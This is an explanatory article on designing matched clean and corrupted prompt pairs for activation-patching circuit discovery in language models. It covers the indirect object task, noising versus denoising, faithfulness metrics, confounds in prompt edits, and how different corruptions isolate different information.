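# Designing Matched Prompt Pairs for Circuit Discovery

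## What is a circuit, and how do pairs of prompts reveal one?

Circuit discovery is a set of methods for finding which parts of a neural network carry out a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Most circuit discovery work on language models compares two runs of the same model, one on a prompt that produces the behaviour and one on an altered version that changes or removes it. Researchers copy a piece of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If the output shifts, that piece plays some part in the behaviour.

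Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Patching* that this was still the dominant approach in November 2026. They criticize it because prompt pairs are laborious to write and the resulting circuit depends on how the pairs are written. Their method searches for a circuit using paraphrases of the same prompt instead of pairs, but they still need corrupted activations to score the circuits they find.

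### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds its result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Layers communicate by reading from the stream and adding to it, and the stream does no processing of its own.

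Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens, so a head working at the end of a sentence can bring in information about a name near the start. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and still the model usually studied in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

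One can draw all this as a graph in which the heads and MLP layers are nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph, or subset of the nodes and edges, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. "Component" means any unit that a researcher can intervene on, whether a head, an MLP layer or an edge. Interventions on edges are more precise. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a change to a head's output reaches every later component, whereas a change to an edge reaches only the component at its far end.

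### The indirect object task

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", most readers would expect "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a test from such sentences and called it indirect object identification. They wrote 15 templates and filled them with random places, objects and single-token names.

Before it picks a next token, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. The measure of performance here is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one, in this case Mary minus John. GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

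Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for using the logit difference instead of the probability of "Mary". Some components raise the logits of all names alike, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels this effect. Components also add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to a logit difference roughly add up too. Probabilities don't add up this way, because raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

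Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) reduce attention to "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 study of GPT-2 small, chose the same task because the answer is one token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare against.

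### Activation patching in three runs

The basic experiment is activation patching, and it needs a contrast pair. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. For its partner, the corrupted prompt, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, changed the second "John" to a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Neither Mary nor John is now the obvious answer, and the model gives them roughly equal probability. (Other alterations are possible, and they isolate other things.) The experiment then goes as follows, with invented numbers:

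1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, say 3.5.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activation of every component, meaning the vector it outputs. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, is 0.5.
3. Patched run: run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the corrupted run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual. The logit difference is now 2.0.

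The patching effect is the change that this one replacement causes:

$$S = Y(x, M(x_{corr})) - Y(x, M(x))$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt and $x_{corr}$ the corrupted one. $M$ is the component's activation on the prompt in brackets, and $Y$ is the output measure, the logit difference. In the example, S = 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5, so the component pushed the output towards "Mary". A positive score means that the component pushed the output away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads and named them negative name movers. The formula comes from Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025). *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, their paper, warns that several well-known papers compute the effect in the opposite direction.

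### Noising and denoising

Noising copies a component's corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether its normal activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses denoising and reports the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch restores. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and noising a component removes half of that gap. If denoising the same component raises the logit difference from 0.5 to 1.1, it restores (1.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 20%, of the gap.

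Heimersheim and Nanda explain this asymmetry with two small imaginary circuits. In the first, a component C works only if it gets the right input from both A and B (an AND gate). Noising either one alone breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted. In the second circuit, C needs only one of its two inputs (an OR gate). Denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still gives C the input it needs.

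Real models contain something like the OR case. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A researcher who noised only one head at a time could badly underrate the heads that normally do the copying. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem is general, because most discovery methods rely on noising and so recover OR gates only in part or not at all. They propose running both noising and denoising and combining the results.

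Denoising can also miss earlier components that the circuit needs. A late component computes its clean activation from the clean activations of everything before it, so patching it in also carries over their effects on it. Restoring one late head may therefore repair the answer completely, even though the earlier heads were essential to producing it.

Patching heads one by one can miss heads that belong to a circuit. Zhang and Nanda tried it on 500 indirect object prompts, with a corrupted prompt in which Mary does the giving. Using the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had needed a finer method, path patching, which changes a head's effect along chosen routes through the model, as well as a lot of manual inspection.

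### From scores to a circuit

A single pair gives one score per component, and that score may depend heavily on the particular names and objects in the sentence. Researchers therefore average each component's scores over many pairs. If a head scores −1.5, −0.9 and −0.6 on three pairs, its average is −1.0. They then rank the components and keep the top ones, or all those above a threshold. The ranking usually ignores the sign, so that components with a strong negative influence are not dropped. Hanna and colleagues used about 1,000 pairs for the indirect object task and looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that preserve at least 85% of its performance. Méloux and colleagues stress that the resulting circuit is a statistical estimate, which can change with the sample of pairs and the rule for selecting components.

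Doing this exactly takes a lot of compute, because each component needs its own patched run on each pair. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 pairs would require more than 32 million patched runs. Edge attribution patching, the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), estimates all the effects for a pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives a gradient for each edge, the rate at which the output measure changes when the edge's activation changes very slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations estimates the patching effect, but this assumes the rate stays constant between the two, and often it doesn't. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27).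 Even so, on two of three tasks the estimates recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC, a slower automated search that uses real patching. Hanna and colleagues improved the approximation with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that EAP-IG performed best on average in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

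### Faithfulness

Because the scores test components one at a time, researchers also need to check the circuit as a whole. They run the clean prompt, leave the circuit alone, and replace everything outside it with corrupted activations. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $G$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit, with every component replaced. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 and the empty circuit 0.5, the same as a plain run on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit scores 2.9, its faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the full model run on the corrupted prompt, and 1 means it matches the full model on the original prompt. The value can exceed 1 when the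 circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference.

Published percentages are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, which they calculated by dividing the circuit's logit difference (3.10) by the full model's (3.56) without subtracting a baseline. They also replaced activity outside the circuit with averages over many sentences, not with activations from one corrupted partner. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two tested their circuits in the same way. In their own experiments, seemingly minor changes to the test often had a considerable effect on a circuit's score.

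High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, and it was about as faithful as their full one. Its incompleteness appeared only when they knocked out further heads, which reduced the simpler circuit's performance much more than the full model's.

### Why the choice of pair matters

If a component's activation is the same on both prompts, replacing it changes nothing, so its patching effect is exactly zero however important the component is. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss components that represent only that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country. This is mostly an advantage, since it lets researchers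 hold fixed whatever they don't want to study. It is also why Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

Unintended differences between the prompts, which statisticians call confounds, can also affect the scores. If the corrupted prompt is longer or uses a rarer word, components that respond to length or rarity can receive a score too. Testing faithfulness on the same pairs does little to detect this problem, because those pairs contain the same unintended difference.

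Suppose patients on a new drug recover faster than patients on an old one, but doctors gave the new drug mostly to younger people. Age is then a confound, because it differs systematically between the groups along with the drug. We can't tell from the comparison whether the drug or age made the difference.

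## How can a pair be confounded when the experimenter writes both prompts?

In the drug comparison, doctors chose who got the new drug, and age influenced their choice. In activation patching, the researcher runs the same model on the same clean prompt twice and overwrites one component the second time. Every prompt goes through both runs, so no hidden factor can influence which prompts get patched. Syed and colleagues write the patched run in the do-notation of causal inference, which marks a value that someone set rather than observed.

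The researcher sets the component's value directly, but also edits the prompt, and that edit can introduce a confound. In the previous section's notation, the output of the patched run is $Y(x \mid do(M = M(x_{corr})))$, where the "do" covers only the component. The component computes the patched value, $M(x_{corr})$, from the whole corrupted prompt, so that value can carry traces of everything the edit changed, such as the rarity of a name. A patching effect that comes from rarity is real, but it isn't an effect of the target variable, which is the property of the prompt whose processing the researcher wants to locate. Rarity is a nuisance feature here, as are length, word order and topic if the researcher isn't studying them.

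### Compound edits

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model uses a patient's gender in a medical question. The researcher could replace "male" with "female", swap the pronouns, or do both. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call any such edit a compound treatment because it also changes the vocabulary, the grammatical links between words and the token statistics. The researcher knows exactly which words changed, but not how much else the edit affects in how the model processes the prompt.

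Medicine has the same problem. "Surgery" is one treatment on paper, but patients get it from different surgeons, with different results. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, state the condition under which this doesn't matter. Let $Y_j(a, k)$ be the outcome for patient $j$ under treatment $a$ in version $k$ (here, the surgeon). Then

$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k')$$

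for every patient, every treatment and any two versions $k$ and $k'$ of it. VanderWeele had named this condition treatment variation irrelevance in 2009. If it fails, "the effect of surgery" is not a single number, and randomizing doesn't help. A coin toss can decide who has surgery without making the surgeons alike.

For prompt pairs, the treatment is the new value of the target variable, and the version is the wording that produces it. Suppose the prompt is the earlier sentence about Mary and John, with John as the giver, and the target variable is whether a name occurs twice. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" removes the repetition, but so does changing the first, which gives "When Mary and Sally went to the store, John gave a drink to". If a head's output depends only on the first clause, changing the second "John" gives it a patching effect of exactly zero, while changing the first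 may give it a large one. The effect of removing the repetition on this head therefore depends on which "John" is changed.

VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the version of a treatment may matter for one outcome but not another. A patching study has one outcome per component, so a change of wording that doesn't change the model's answer could still change some components' scores.

Social scientists who study how texts affect human readers face the same problem, for instance when they ask whether voters respond to military service in a candidate's biography. According to *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), analysts can usually randomize only which text a reader sees, not the feature inside it, so they need a further assumption about the rest of the text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes producing the texts by steering a language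 model towards or away from a chosen feature. Random assignment then makes the groups of readers comparable, but the steering is rarely "surgical" and probably shifts related features too. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of changing only one attribute of a text from the effect of assigning a label, which may change the rest of the text as well. Researchers usually want the first effect from a prompt pair, but a compound edit gives them something closer to the second.

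### Three ways to respond

The literature on treatment versions contains three responses, which Yang and colleagues apply to prompts. One can narrow the treatment until its remaining versions no longer matter, for example by studying only surgery performed by one surgeon. For prompts, this means making a narrower claim, such as one about the effect of "replacing the subject of the second clause with the other name" instead of the effect of "who receives the drink". One can also keep the broad claim, make the edit in many wordings, and show that the effect is stable across them. Or one can accept that the versions differ and work out what an average over them means.

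An average over versions can be useful. A patient who can't choose the surgeon cares about the average over surgeons, and VanderWeele and Hernan prove that in a randomized trial the usual estimate recovers it even if nobody recorded who operated. However, the average depends on the current mix of versions. Surgery could beat radiation on average even if the best version of radiation, which few hospitals use, beats every version of surgery. With prompts, the researcher creates the mix by choosing the templates and edits. Yang and colleagues compare averages for targeted edits with averages for harmless paraphrases.

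### Groups of prompts without partners

So far, each corrupted prompt has been an edited copy of its clean partner, so the two can differ only in what the edit touched. Some studies instead compare two groups of prompts collected from different sources. This reintroduces ordinary confounding, because a prompt's source determines both its label and much else about it. VanderWeele and Hernan describe a medical counterpart in which a health plan may influence both whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon operates. Anyone estimating the overall effect of surgery then has to adjust for the plan, even if the plan affects recovery in no other way.

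*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines a comparison of this kind. Earlier researchers wanted to know whether language models represent that they are being tested, so they trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions, unlike most user requests, tend to come in rigid formats such as multiple choice.

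Devbunova first matched benchmark questions and user requests on length, since their medians were 248 and 113 characters. This left 1,076 prompts in each group. A probe trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the user requests. Devbunova then had another language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, and the probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect. The probe was mostly detecting the format, which matching on length had not controlled for.

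Some of the rewrites at first accidentally contained filled-in answers. With those answers present, the probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, so one nuisance feature (the filled-in answers) was partly hiding the effect of another (the multiple-choice format).

Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of format and context, and its error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This is weaker evidence that the probe had learned context, because its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, and the conversational evaluation prompts all came from one dialogue dataset. The probe may partly have learned to recognize the datasets. These experiments didn't involve patching, but copying activations between the original two groups would transfer the format along with the context.

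### An example with two heads

Constructed pairs avoid most of this trouble, but an edit that looks clean can still mislead. Suppose two heads in a model affect the indirect object task. Head A finds the name that occurs only once and adds 2 to its logit. Head B adds 1 to the logit of whichever name comes first, regardless of which is repeated. In the sentence about Mary and John, both heads raise Mary's logit, so they contribute 2 + 1 = 3 to the logit difference.

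The table shows what happens when a researcher copies one head's activation from the corrupted prompt into the clean run. The correct answer to each clean prompt is Mary, and the logit difference is always Mary's logit minus John's.

| Edit | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the names throughout; answer listed first | Mary and John … John gave | John and Mary … Mary gave | −4 | −2 |
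| Change only the repeated name in the second clause | Mary and John … John gave | Mary and John … Mary gave | −4 | 0 |
| Exchange the names throughout; answer listed second | John and Mary … John gave | Mary and John … Mary gave | −4 | +2 |

Exchanging the names throughout keeps the words, length and grammar the same, but it changes both which name comes first and which name occurs twice. Head A switches from adding 2 to Mary's logit to adding 2 to John's, so its contribution to the logit difference goes from +2 to −2, a change of −4. Head B's contribution goes from +1 to −1, a change of −2. B therefore looks relevant to the task, with half the effect of A. Collecting a thousand more pairs of this kind would make the −2 more precise, but it would not show which of the two changes caused it.

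Changing only the repeated name in the second clause solves the problem for head B. "Mary" comes first in both prompts, so B's activation is the same in both and its patching effect is 0.

The researcher could also keep the full exchange but list the answer second in half of the clean prompts, which is known as counterbalancing. B's effect is then −2 in half the pairs and +2 in the other half, so it averages 0, while A's effect stays at −4. If the researcher instead picks the order at random for each pair, B's average will only be close to 0. With 100 pairs, it would typically differ from 0 by about 2/√100 = 0.2.

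Balancing works only if the scores keep their signs until they are averaged. If the researcher takes absolute values first, every pair gives B a score of 2 and A a score of 4, so B again scores half as high as A, just as it would without balancing. Taking the absolute value after averaging avoids this problem. B stays at 0, and a head that consistently makes the right answer less likely, such as a negative name mover, keeps its high rank.

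Widely used methods take absolute values before averaging over pairs. Syed and colleagues do this with their scores, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) do it in *AtP* with their fast gradient-based estimate. Kramár and colleagues have a good reason, which is that effects of opposite sign often cancel across prompts, and because the estimates are imprecise, an important component could score near zero and be dropped. But they define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which is 0 for head B, while their estimate would give it 2. They recommend checking the top-ranked components with exact patching afterwards, and a check that used their definition would remove B.

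Kramár and colleagues also measure how much cancellation there is, with a ratio that compares the sum of the signed effects with the sum of their sizes:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum I\right|}{\sum \left|I\right|}$$

Here $I$ is a component's patching effect on one pair. In the counterbalanced set, the ratio is 0 for head A and 1 for head B. A high ratio could therefore be a warning that a component follows the feature the researcher balanced. Kramár and colleagues did not propose the ratio for this purpose. A high ratio can also have other causes, such as a component that helps on some sentences and hurts on others.

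Scores change sign fairly often in real models. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) scored the edges of GPT-2 on ten samples of indirect object prompts, and 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. They suspect noise and filter out such edges by resampling the data. But a component like head B would also change sign between samples of a counterbalanced set, because its average score is close to zero. We therefore can't tell from a changing sign alone whether an edge's score is noisy or the edge responds strongly to something that the design has balanced out.

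### When word order is part of the method

Whether including head B is a mistake depends on the question. B does raise Mary's logit, and it helps the model get the answer right when the answer always comes first. It therefore belongs in an explanation of how the model completes those particular sentences, but not in one of how the model uses the repetition of a name.

The confound matters because researchers name circuits after behaviours, such as indirect object identification, and a reader will expect the circuit to be the same when the answer comes second. If the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, as Mueller and colleagues hold, one could consistently assign head B to the circuit for exchanging two names throughout a sentence, but researchers don't name their circuits that way.

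A model can also use word order to get the answer, even though a person explaining the indirect object rule would probably not mention it. The S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found rely on it heavily. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that the dominant part of the heads' signal marks a position. It steers attention away from either the first or the second name in the opening clause, depending on where the repeated name stands.

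Swapping the names throughout doesn't change this position signal, because the repeated name comes second in both prompts. The edit that exaggerates head B's importance would therefore also hide much of what the S-inhibition heads do.

Changing the word order alone wouldn't separate the two cases. In the corrupted prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is still Mary, but head B now adds to John's logit. The S-inhibition signal steers attention away from the first name, which in the clean prompt is Mary. Patching either one would therefore lower the logit difference. A better test keeps the order fixed and changes which name occurs twice, which changes the S-inhibition signal but not head B's output.

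### Do papers state what they assume?

A researcher who says that a component responds to the target variable has to assume something about the edit. Statisticians call this an identification assumption, a condition without which no amount of data can determine the causal quantity. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers in mechanistic interpretability state such assumptions. A single coder went through 10 papers in detail, including the one by Wang and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind the claim, and three more did so to some extent.

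Two people then coded 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and found no dedicated section in any of them. They counted 19 papers that relied on a measure instead of stated assumptions, or 26 if disagreements were settled the other way.

Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so we can't infer from the counts how common the problem is in the field. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The zero out of 30 also adds little to the zero out of 10, because reading an abstract is unlikely to reveal a section of the main text. The detailed part contains at least one error. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but Wang and colleagues tested every head and reported a circuit of 26. Still, Lin and Liu found no such section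 in 10 papers, several of them very influential, and that finding is easy to check and seems hard to dispute.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions that authors should state when they use activation patching: that the circuit covers all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant, and that the output measure captures the property of interest. None of these concerns the prompt pair. A sensible addition would be that anything else the edit could change either doesn't affect the scores, or the researcher has held it fixed or balanced it out. Lin and Liu want authors to test at least one assumption and to explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. The added assumption is easier to test than most, since the researcher can write another corrupted prompt and rerun the experiment.

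## What does each way of altering a prompt isolate?

The prompt "The Colosseum is in" is in English, names a landmark and needs a place to complete it. A model's activations carry all of this information, and Heimersheim and Nanda use the example to show how different corrupted prompts separate it. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the question. An Italian translation changes the language but keeps the landmark. Asking for the landmark's country instead of its city changes only the fact the model has to recall. A component can have a large patching effect in one of these comparisons and none in the others.

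Some methods overwrite activations with a constant or add noise to the input instead of using a second prompt. This saves work but makes it harder to say what the intervention removed.

### Zeros and averages

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which removes everything the component contributes, whether or not it relates to the task. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and later layers depend on it. Zeroing the head removes that vector too, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to indirect objects. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy in practice.

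"Interpretability in the Wild" uses mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps what the prompts share and removes what varies between them. If the names differ from prompt to prompt, a name mover head's average output no longer favours "Mary", but it can still indicate that the next word is a name.

The result therefore depends on the reference prompts. One name occurs twice in every ordinary indirect object prompt, so an average over such prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". They averaged separately for each template, because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

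### Activations from another prompt

Averaging many activations may produce a vector that the model never produces on any single prompt. Copying activations from a real prompt avoids this. The simplest choice is a random prompt from the same task, a method researchers call resampling. For arithmetic, Mueller and colleagues pair "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" with "The sum of 42 and 29 is:". Both prompts ask for addition in the same words, so a component that represents only "this is an addition problem" has a patching effect of zero. The comparison finds components that handle the particular numbers.

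The same paper also includes narrower edits. Changing the prompt to "The sum of 21 and 60 is:" keeps both tens digits and removes the carry from the ones column, but it also changes both ones digits.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the size of the scores. Head A from the previous section adds 2 to the logit of the name that occurs only once. Its patching effect was −4 when the corrupted prompt made Mary the giver. Copying its activation from "Anna and Paul … Paul gave" makes it add 2 to Anna's logit, which doesn't enter the logit difference, so the effect is only −2. A threshold of 3 on the effect's magnitude would include the head in the circuit in the first case but not in the second.

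### Name, position and repetition

Edits to an indirect object prompt can change three pieces of information: which name is the answer, where that name appears in the first clause, and whether any name appears twice. The table extends a list by Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Edit | Prompt | Answer | Answer's position | Does a name occur twice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | Mary and John … John gave | Mary | First | Yes |
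| Make the other person the giver | Mary and John … Mary gave | John | Second | Yes |
| Exchange the names throughout | John and Mary … Mary gave | John | First | Yes |
| Reverse the names in the first clause | John and Mary … John gave | Mary | Second | Yes |
| Use new names in the same pattern | Anna and Paul … Paul gave | Anna | First | Yes |
| Make a third person the giver | Mary and John … Sally gave | None | None | No |
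| Use three unrelated names | Anna and Paul … Sally gave | None | None | No |

Exchanging the names throughout leaves the answer in first position, so a component that represents only the position has no patching effect. Reversing the first clause changes the answer's position but not its name, so it misses a component that represents only the name. Making Mary the giver changes both, so it finds both kinds of component but doesn't distinguish them. None of these three edits removes the repetition, so a researcher needs one of the last two edits to find a component that signals only that some name has occurred twice.

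Using three unrelated names changes the most and preserves little besides the sentence structure. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such broad edits for checking that a circuit is complete, and narrow ones for working out what each component does. Mueller and colleagues supply eight edits for each indirect object prompt. They use the edit that makes a third person the giver to compare circuit discovery methods.

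### Noise or a different word?

In 2022, Meng and colleagues popularized a method that needs no second prompt. They added random noise to the embeddings (the model's input vectors) of the key words. In "The Colosseum is in", the noise obscures the landmark and leaves the other words unchanged. But the noisy vectors don't correspond to any word, so the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

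Zhang and Nanda tested in 2023 whether this matters. They compared noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key word for a similar one with the same number of tokens. The noise was large, at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. (With slightly less, the model can sometimes still recover the answer.)

Their first test used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They corrupted the subject of each prompt and then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' claim that early-to-middle MLP layers are mainly responsible for recalling facts. With replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacement did. But on addition and subtraction in another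 model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four.

The second test used 500 indirect object prompts. Zhang and Nanda either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to it, and counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Using the logit difference, they detected five helpful heads by replacing the name, and the same five plus a duplicate token head by adding noise. When they measured the probability of "Mary" instead, noise missed two of the five and gave a negative score to a head that normally helps by detecting the repetition.

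Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After replacement, they attended to the new correct name in the same way, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. This alone is weak evidence, because they might also split their attention between Mary and John if a third person were the giver. Stronger evidence is that restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only about half of it (0.49) after noise. Those heads normally keep the name movers from attending to the wrong name, so the noise must also have disrupted something else.

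Which words were corrupted made a bigger difference. Changing the second "John" had revealed S-inhibition heads but missed most of the name movers. Zhang and Nanda then replaced both names in the first clause and left the second "John" alone, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, John gave a drink to". Using the logit difference, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. Adding noise to the same two names picked out the same five heads.

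A likely explanation is that "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head can direct attention to the first name, but the name movers then copy "Anna". Only restoring a name mover's own output brings back "Mary". Neither experiment alone would have revealed the main steps of the circuit.

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing a word wherever a suitable substitute exists. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had not used noise much recently.

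### Letter or place in the list?

Mueller and colleagues argue that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. In their example, the indirect object task, replacing one of the original names with a random name makes the task choosing the correct name over a random one, rather than simply producing the correct name. Their benchmark therefore fixes which prompts are paired, so that everyone who uses it studies the same contrast.

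One of their multiple-choice questions states that salmon meat is pink, asks for its colour, and offers four options: A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for pink. Moving "pink" to third place changes both the answer's place in the list and its letter, from D to C. Relabelling the original options E, Z, F and L changes the answer's letter to L but leaves it in fourth place. A component that represents only the place has an effect in the first comparison and none in the second.

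Making both changes at once gives a sharper test. "Pink" is now third, with the label F. When a researcher copies an activation from this prompt into the original run, the model should answer C, the third letter in the original list, if the activation carries the place, and F if it carries the letter. Mueller and colleagues trained a method to find the relevant directions within an activation and tested it on easy science questions in the same format. In the best layer, models gave the predicted answer 84–88% of the time for the place and 94–99% for the letter, depending on the model.

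Unusual labels also make the questions harder. Gemma-2 2B answered all of the original colour questions correctly but only 70% of those with random letters, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B fell from 100% to 52%. Activations from these prompts could therefore reflect difficulty with the format as well as the change of letter. In the test with both changes, Mueller and colleagues dropped every question that the model got wrong in either version. This removes the failures but limits the result to questions the model could answer despite the unusual labels. Numerals are safer, since both models correctly answered at least 98% of the questions that used them.

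### A relation or a type of word?

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. A model might read "Moldova – Chisinau, Georgia – Tbilisi, Tanzania – Dodoma, Germany –" and continue with "Berlin". It could be using the relation between country and capital, or only the fact that the second item is always a city. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) designed corrupted prompts that separate these two possibilities in Gemma-2 2B.

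They patched the connections that run from each example's output (here, the capital) to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The corrupted prompts kept the number of tokens in each item the same and altered the examples in one of several ways:

- Other correct pairs, such as Montenegro and Podgorica, change the words but keep the relation.
- Wrong cities, such as Zagreb for Georgia, break the relation but keep the type of word.
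- Random words in place of the capitals remove both.

Patching in other correct pairs did no harm, so the connections don't need to carry the particular words. Patching in pairs with the wrong cities made the model fail, so the connections must carry something about the relation. The same was true of three of the other four tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense. In the fourth, matching athletes to their sports, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy when the patched examples paired athletes with the wrong sports. It apparently recognizes that task from the types of word alone. Replacing the outputs with random words disrupted both kinds of task, so Bakalova and colleagues would have missed the difference if they had used only that corruption.

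On a task that capitalizes words, with three examples in the prompt, the circuit's accuracy was 89%. Patching the connections between one example's output and the next lowered it to 81% when the patched outputs were other capitalized words and to 56% when they were arbitrary words. These connections seem to carry mostly the type of output, plus some information about the task itself.

The study also shows how zero ablation can mislead. Cho and colleagues (2025) zeroed connections through the separators between inputs and outputs. Performance dropped, and they suggested that the separators pass on information about the inputs. Bakalova and colleagues kept the separators in their corrupted prompts, and patching the corresponding connections did little harm. The separators may indicate only that the prompt follows a template, and patching preserves that information while zeroing removes it.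 But the two studies used different separators, so this doesn't settle why performance dropped in the earlier one.

### A different question or a larger circuit?

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with all this. They studied models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. If a researcher hides one amino acid in one copy, the model can usually fill it in from the other.

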